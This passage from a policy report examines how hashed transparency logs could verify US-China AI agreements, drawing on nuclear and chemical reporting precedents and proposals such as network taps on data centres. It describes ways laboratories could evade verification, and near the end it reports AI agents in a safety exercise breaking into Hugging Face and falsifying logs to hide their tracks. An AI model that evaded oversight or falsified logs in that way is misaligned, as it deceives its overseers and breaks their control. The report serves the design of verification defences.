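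Between the two versions, the developers replaced a blockchain with a Merkle tree log made by the company DataTrails. Vestergaard and colleagues say the new system needs far less computing and confirms transactions within seconds. They also say it protects against forks, even ones created by DataTrails, partly because it distributes copies of the log. However, the tests they describe concern reporting errors and ease of use on a single company's platform, and provide no evidence of how the system would perform with a dishonest operator.

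The project involved 23 organisations. Twelve national authorities, two industry bodies, a civil society group and the OPCW spent a total of 362 hours testing the second version. Most of their objections were legal or political. Some authorities would have to change the law before using outside software, and some worried that the OPCW would gain access to individual sales, which the convention does not require companies to disclose. One authority wanted data entry to start with the government instead of companies, which would have removed the platform's main advantage. Authorities were more receptive to a system that the OPCW itself would offer.

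One critic said the project would be "balancing the books for the sake of balancing the books", because smugglers do not declare their shipments. Vestergaard and colleagues reply that officials cannot identify suspicious transfers while most honest ones fail to match. By May 2025 the platform had handled only fictional trade, and the Stimson Center was still estimating the cost of a possible next stage, a tabletop exercise with three or four national authorities.

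### Laboratories without a counterpart

The biggest difference between these systems and a log of AI activity is that a shipment has a recipient and a training run does not. If A's factory omits a shipment of uranium, B's receipt has no matching entry, but if laboratory A1 omits a training run, no other party has a record of it. The national aggregator and the root log only pass on what A1 reported, so all three levels contain only A1's account.

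Some AI activity involves two parties that could each keep a record. When a laboratory rents computers from a cloud company, both could log each job. Chip sales, like chemical sales, have a buyer and a seller. An agreement could require both sides to log these transactions, and the laboratories' and companies' logs could then feed different aggregators. But a laboratory that owns its data centre has no second party to log its jobs. The closest substitute would be an instrument that the laboratory does not control, such as the cable taps that Cankaya and colleagues propose, which would produce a second record.

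The second difference is that nuclear material remains available for inspection. A plant that conceals a delivery in March still has the fuel in June, and an inspector can find it. Chips look the same in June whether or not they trained a model in March, and the laboratory can delete or move the model and working files. A reporting delay of up to two months is tolerable for uranium because the inspector can measure it later, but an AI laboratory could use that time to rewrite its account. The laboratory therefore has to commit to its records within minutes or hours, and any instruments have to record the computing while it happens.

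The third difference is that hashes cannot show that two records nearly match. Officials can accept two reports that differ by a few grams, and Frazar and colleagues' software does so automatically, but the hashes of 20.000 tonnes and 19.999 tonnes are unrelated. If a cloud company and a laboratory each log their own measurement of the same job, their entries will rarely be identical. They could agree on a shared record before either of them logs it, as SLAFKA's recipient accepts the shipper's figures, and log their own measurements separately. Both would also need to add the same random string to the shared record before hashing it. Otherwise, somebody has to read both records and judge whether they agree.

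Other parts of arms control would transfer more easily to AI logs, including the IAEA's common reporting format and its practice of adding corrections without deleting the original entries. The chemical figures also show why an agreement should define a training run precisely and require each run to be logged as a separate event, since yearly totals would lead to arguments about rounding and thresholds. The OPCW can hardly treat every discrepancy as a sign of cheating when 70% of declared transfers have one, but two conflicting log checkpoints of the same size are much harder to attribute to clerical error.

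Hashes could improve on the existing systems in one respect, by letting the three inspectorates that receive Finland's data check that they have the same version. Each operator would sign a single monthly report and send it to all three, which would then exchange its 32-byte hash. They would not need to share a database or change what they may read. If the hashes differed, the inspectorates would know which report to investigate. Matching hashes would show that the operator had sent all three the same report, but not that the report was true.

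## What has been proposed and built for AI records

A training run has no recipient who could keep a second record of it, and most proposals for verifying AI agreements try to create that second record. It might come from inspectors who re-run some of the work, instruments on the data centre's cables, or an outside body that holds hashes of the models. The proposals differ in who keeps the records and what other states receive, and these differences determine whether anyone could detect a fork.

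### Accounting for every chip-hour

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, proposes that inspectors count AI chips and install cameras to make sure the chips stay in declared data centres. Each data centre would then keep a registry of what its chips do, and a verifier would check the registry, partly by re-running some of the declared jobs. Finally, the data centre would have to show that its remaining unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation.

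For example, 10,000 chips running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the verifier has confirmed jobs that account for 7 million of them, a forbidden run that needs 1 million cannot have taken place on those chips.

This registry is in effect a laboratory log without the hashes, and a laboratory could fork it. Laboratory A1 could give B's inspectors a registry in which a large training run used 3 million chip-hours, and give C's inspectors one in which customer requests used those hours. Both registries would total 7.2 million chip-hours. C might discover the deception by asking to re-run an invented job for which A1 had no data, but not by adding up the hours. If A1 had to log its registry and sign a checkpoint every evening, B and C could detect the fork by comparing two hashes.

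Scher and Thiergart expect this kind of verification to be difficult. Re-running jobs requires computers that both sides trust, and a state could spread a forbidden run over many sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each. They see promise in attaching a secure processor to each AI chip, which could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared job. In November 2024 they thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years. If both states trusted the processor, the snapshots would be a second record.

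### Evidence from machines and from people

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of verification, based on earlier research and 18 expert interviews:

- security features inside AI chips, which could make the chips log traces of their own activity
- network taps that intercept the data chips exchange
- sensors that measure, for example, how much power a data centre uses
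- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

They argue that each layer, if fully implemented, could verify compliance by itself, so a cheat would have to get past all of them. But they expect that cheats could get around the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress. The chip layer offers the most detail, but the verifier has to trust the chip's supplier, so China would be unlikely to accept logs from American-designed chips as evidence about American laboratories.

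The three layers that rely on people need no new technology, and one of them would work well with signed logs. Suppose an employee of A1 learns that the laboratory keeps a second version of its log, and smuggles out a checkpoint of it. B can verify A1's signature and compare the checkpoint with the one A1 sent, so it does not have to take the employee's word. If the employee brought out an unsigned document instead, they would have to persuade B that it was genuine.

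The University of Oxford's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists an "asymmetric burden of proof" for negative claims among the main challenges. A state can produce records to show that it trained a particular model, but to show that it trained no other, it has to account for all its chips. One scheme in the report combines simple verification hardware in each data centre with a data centre that both sides have verified, which would run privacy-preserving computations on the results.

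On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which discusses how governments can turn broad goals into checkable claims. It distinguishes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Transparency logs would support all three, since inspectors, mathematical proofs and instruments all need a record that nobody can quietly change. Shih and colleagues say that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research, testing, and talks with public authorities and industry.

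### Hashing the traffic of a data centre

The working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) builds on the cable taps that could serve as a laboratory's missing counterpart. It assumes, as a worst case, that the prover, who owns the data centre, is a government colluding with all its companies to break the rules, and that the verifier is a rival government colluding with its own companies to steal the prover's models and data. In an agreement between A and B, each would be the prover for its own data centres and the verifier for the other's.

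Suppose B is verifying a data centre in A.

1. A customer's request enters a group of perhaps a few hundred AI chips, and the answer leaves by the same link. A tap on that link sees both, along with all other traffic.
2. The tap hashes the traffic in small groups of network packets, without interpreting it.
3. The hashes leave through an optical fibre. A passive glass splitter duplicates the light, so A and B receive the same hashes, and both store them.
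4. A recalculates the hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that B's tap is sending nothing else. A keeps the traffic itself, or the means to reproduce it, and writes a list of what each stretch of hashes represents.
5. Later, B picks some hashes at random. A must supply the traffic behind them to a sealed set of computers inside its own data centre.
6. These computers check the traffic against the hashes, re-run the work and look for violations. At least three separate systems do this, one trusted by A, one by B and one by a third party. A result leaves the room only if they agree.

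If nothing is wrong, B learns only that the hashes it picked passed. Not even encrypted traffic leaves the data centre.

The tap sends no timestamps, because a malicious device could hide information in their last digits. Instead, A and B record when they receive each hash, so B knows when A committed to the traffic without trusting A's clock.

With an ordinary laboratory log, B relies on the laboratory to enter every job. In this design, B's own instrument makes the entries, so B has to trust only equipment it built and the guards and sensors that protect it. A can still hide work by doing it somewhere else. When a commenter on Cankaya's draft pointed out that the system fails if A has data centres unknown to B, Cankaya agreed and said that the draft leaves chip tracking out of scope.

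#### What C can learn

The splitter prevents a fork between A and B, since both receive the same light, but it doesn't protect C. If C gets its copy of the hashes from B, then B is a custodian and could help A by giving C a different set. C could install its own taps, but A may not want a second foreign government's equipment on its cables.

Cankaya raises a possible improvement as an open question: whether the taps should sign the roots of Merkle mountain ranges. A Merkle mountain range is a row of finished Merkle trees that can grow without anyone rebuilding the old ones. Cankaya worries that A might drop hashes before they reach B, and a signed root would expose the gap. Signed roots would also be log checkpoints, so C could compare the root it received from B with the one A holds. Because A and B have the same hashes in the same order, both could enter the same root in their national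 logs.

C could store much less data than B. One of Cankaya's calculations assumes 200,000 chips answering 17 billion requests a day. If the taps produced one 32-byte hash per request, the hashes would total about 540 GB a day. B might want to store them all, but C could keep only the signed roots and check any single hash with a proof of 34 hashes, or about 1.1 kB.

#### How many requests to check

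The number of samples B needs does not depend on the size of the data centre. If a share p of all requests breaks the rules and B checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is

```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

B has a 95% chance of catching a 1% violation rate with 300 samples, or a 0.1% rate with 3,000.

Cankaya also considers replacing the sealed computers with zero-knowledge proofs. The zkLLM system took 803 seconds on one graphics processor to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, 100 of the 200,000 processors (0.05%) could check about 11,000 requests a day. If every proof succeeded, B could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's requests broke the rules.

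But 0.028% of 17 billion daily requests is 4.8 million. A laboratory that kept its forbidden work to 0.01%, or 1.7 million requests a day, would escape one day's audit about a third of the time, but a full week of audits only about once in 2,000 attempts. The deterrent therefore comes from repeated audits. Cankaya relies on this, arguing that states that want to stay in an agreement cannot risk being caught even once.

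For a model 100 times larger, each proof would take about ten times as much computation, if the trend zkLLM measured on smaller models continues. The same audit would then need 1,000 processors, or 0.5% of the fleet.

#### When a check fails

Cankaya distinguishes three kinds of failure. If A cannot produce traffic that matches a hash, A has failed the challenge. If the re-run gives a different answer, A may have lied about the job, or there may have been a technical fault. If the three systems disagree, nothing leaves the room, and the disagreement needs investigating. Each fault can leak one bit of A's secrets, and B could cause faults deliberately, so the agreement has to limit how many it allows.

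The first kind of failure could also be innocent. If a disk error changes one bit of the stored traffic, the whole hash changes, and A appears to have replaced the data. A could then try every one-bit correction until the hash matches. For a megabyte of traffic, that means about eight million attempts, or a few hours' work for one processor core. A match would prove that A had recovered the original.

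Failures that depend on judgement are harder to resolve. Whether a model is on an approved list has a definite answer, but somebody has to judge whether a conversation helped with a prohibited project. Cankaya would use AI inspectors for such questions. Several commenters thought these inspectors would raise so many false alarms that a cheat could hide among them. If the inspectors wrongly flagged one request in 1,000, then with 11,000 checks a day B would see about eleven false alarms and, in the example above, one real violation. B would have to investigate all twelve or start ignoring them.

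Another commenter doubted that A could re-run its work exactly, since many parts of the software would have to behave identically every time. Cankaya replied that this is normal when a model answers requests, and has demonstrated exact re-runs with a small open model, Qwen3 4B. The commenter conceded that point but maintained that training was harder. Cankaya suggests starting with requests and auditing finished models until methods for training are ready. An agreement that limits training runs depends most on those methods, so it would have to wait for them.

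#### Models committed to an outside body

Cankaya also gives examples of rules that the United States and China might adopt. One would require laboratories to report AI systems during and after training, and to commit every saved copy of a model, with the training data used up to that point, to at least one independent governing body. (Engineers also call these saved copies checkpoints, but they are unrelated to log checkpoints.) The body would receive hashes and never see the models.

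A register like this would help in later inspections. If A1 claims that a model now serving customers is the one it registered in March, the inspector can hash the model and compare the result with the registered hash. Without the register, A1 could show the inspector a harmless model and run another.

The words "at least one" leave open the main question of custody, which is whether one governing body or more should keep a register. If only one does, every state depends on that body to show everyone the same register. If two do, A1 could commit different models to each. Each body should therefore keep its register as a one-slot log, with one place for each model and training stage, and exchange checkpoints with the other.

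### Where the proposals fit

The proposals with a clear place for the record correspond to different parts of the four designs compared earlier.

| Proposal | What goes into the record | Who keeps the contents | What outsiders hold | Closest design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart's registry | What each chip did | The data centre | The results of their checks | A laboratory log with no level above it |
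| Cankaya's network taps | All traffic in and out of a group of chips | The prover | Every hash, received directly | Direct watching by one rival |
| Cankaya's rule on saved models | Models, training data and related software | The laboratory | Hashes, at one or more independent bodies | An international register |

Cankaya's system has no national aggregator, no root log and no cross-anchoring. This design is reasonable for two rival states that each install their own taps, but not once other states join.

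A commenter on the draft asked whether training across several data centres would have to be illegal, and suggested instead that the hashes leaving one should match the hashes entering another, so that data centres could provide evidence about each other. Nuclear inspectors do similar transit matching for shipments of uranium, but here the two records would be identical because both taps would record the same bytes. Cankaya warned that the traffic between data centres would be extremely heavy and the links hard to secure, and suggested sampling the links at random.

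### What engineers have built

Engineers have built several of the parts these proposals need, mostly as prototypes. Amodo Design, an engineering company, has compared ways of tapping data-centre cables without disturbing them. It is still investigating whether a passive splitter leaves enough light on the fastest links, which send 53 to 112 billion symbols a second. If it does not, taps could still cover the slower links that carry customers' requests, but might not cover the links that carry most training traffic.

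In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo says it needs guidance from companies and governments on what to verify first, because some tools can support only one claim. One such claim is that a data centre is serving a model that has passed certain tests, and another is that a training run follows agreed code and data. Both claims could be logged, with the hash of the approved model or code entered before the work starts.

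Amodo has also run early experiments on wiping memory. The verifier fills a machine's memory with random data, then asks for randomly chosen pieces. If the machine returns them correctly within a time limit, it has no room left for a hidden model.

Researchers at Rice University reprogrammed a network switch to remove hidden messages from packet headers and timing. Cankaya thinks a treaty would need a simpler device, with the logic built into its circuits, and says nobody has made one.

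VCT could help settle a dispute about what an AI model said in a particular conversation, but it does not cover training runs.

The taps, re-runs and proofs come from separate projects that use different models and machines. Cankaya lists the redundant design, in which devices check each other and none is assumed to be trustworthy, among the things engineers have yet to validate and attack. So there is some evidence that the parts are feasible, but much less that they would work together inside a rival's data centre.

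### Reports to governments

According to the UN's *Verification of frontier AI* (2025), the EU, the United States and China have passed laws or started initiatives under which oversight bodies audit AI developers, and developers must document and report what their systems can do. The brief adds that this self-reporting does not replace external oversight, and it recommends audit trails that are hard to falsify, possibly using cryptography.

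A report to country A's government gives country B nothing to compare, and A could rewrite it without B noticing. Adding a hash of each report to a national log, and sending the log's checkpoints abroad, would at least make later changes to a report's contents or date detectable. B would not have to read the reports, so this might be an easier first step than sharing records of computing.

A national log of reports also needs a rule about what companies must report. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the United States and China would each first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on when an incident is serious enough to report to the other side.

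California might act before the federal government. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article republished by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, the state senator Jerry McNerney suggested that the state could build trust and a framework first, then extend it. A register in California would give foreign governments a custodian outside the federal government, though China might reasonably count the state and federal governments as one American party.

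### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September 2026. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). At the end of that week's summit, the two presidents agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents and to continue the talks by November, according to *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (Khaleej Times, 2026). The Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (聯合新聞網) gave 27 November as the date of the next round.

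Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Trump then announced that they would set up "joint guardrails", but gave no details of what these would be or when they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

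Bessent described a more specific promise. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said the presidents had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that this promise did not appear in any written statement after the talks. The promise would also be hard to verify. A log could show that an officer approved an order, but not whether the officer had time to think about it, and governments are unlikely to open their command records to a rival. According to the Oxford report, detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons are likely to face severe political obstacles.

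The incident channel is therefore closer to what logs could support, but it carries messages without keeping a shared record of them. Some experts doubt that the two governments will go much further soon. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times, in *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". In the VOA report on the channel, Chris McGuire, a former US security official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that US-China relations allow.

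Chip policy may also remove rented computing, one of the few natural sources of a second record. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department moved to restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies can rent in overseas data centres. If Chinese companies then moved work to their own data centres, only one party would be left to log it.

### Chinese proposals for shared records

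Some Chinese specialists have called for stronger records. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026), Dong Ting of Tsinghua University argues that rivals should build ways to verify each other's claims without waiting for political trust. Dong writes that well-designed AI systems could produce tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did, and that "none of these records need sit with the developer alone".

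Dong does not say who else should hold them, but does say that Beijing cannot separate evaluations of American companies' closed models from those companies' interests, and that Washington finds open safety pledges of little use without outside verification. Neither government would therefore accept the other's national body as the sole custodian. Dong's call for continuous, independent and jointly designed verification would fit cross-anchored national logs, a jointly run root log, or both.

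Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed in the article republished in 华尔街见闻 that the November talks settle which AI incidents the two countries must report, how quickly, what information they must share, and what happens if one fails to do so. It argued that without a reporting system, nobody can keep a record of cases or learn how the risks develop. According to Lim and Kok, Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, wants designated contacts and a common classification of incidents to clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis.

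A reporting deadline needs a trustworthy date. Suppose an AI agent from a laboratory in country A breaks into a hospital's computers in country B. A tells B three days later, and B accuses A of hiding the incident until B found it. If A had entered a hash of its first internal report in a log and sent B the log's checkpoint on the evening of the break-in, A could disclose the report and show that it existed by then. A could log every incident this way, including those too minor to report, without revealing what any of them was.

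The channel could carry these checkpoints every day, so that somebody would notice the first missed message. A hotline that both sides use only in emergencies may not work when they need it. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US planes accidentally bombed China's embassy in Belgrade.

Such logs would also protect a laboratory from its own AI systems. According to VOA, the agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an OpenAI safety exercise tried to cover their tracks by falsifying logs. A commenter on Cankaya's draft noted that its threat model includes only human cheats, and that a scheming model could work through permitted channels and leave traffic that passes every hash check. A log can stop a model from rewriting the evidence later, though it cannot reveal that kind of scheming. If the laboratory sends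 its national body a checkpoint every ten minutes, an agent that gains control of the laboratory's log can secretly change only the entries made since the last checkpoint. For this purpose, the national body must be out of the agent's reach but does not have to be independent of the laboratory's management.
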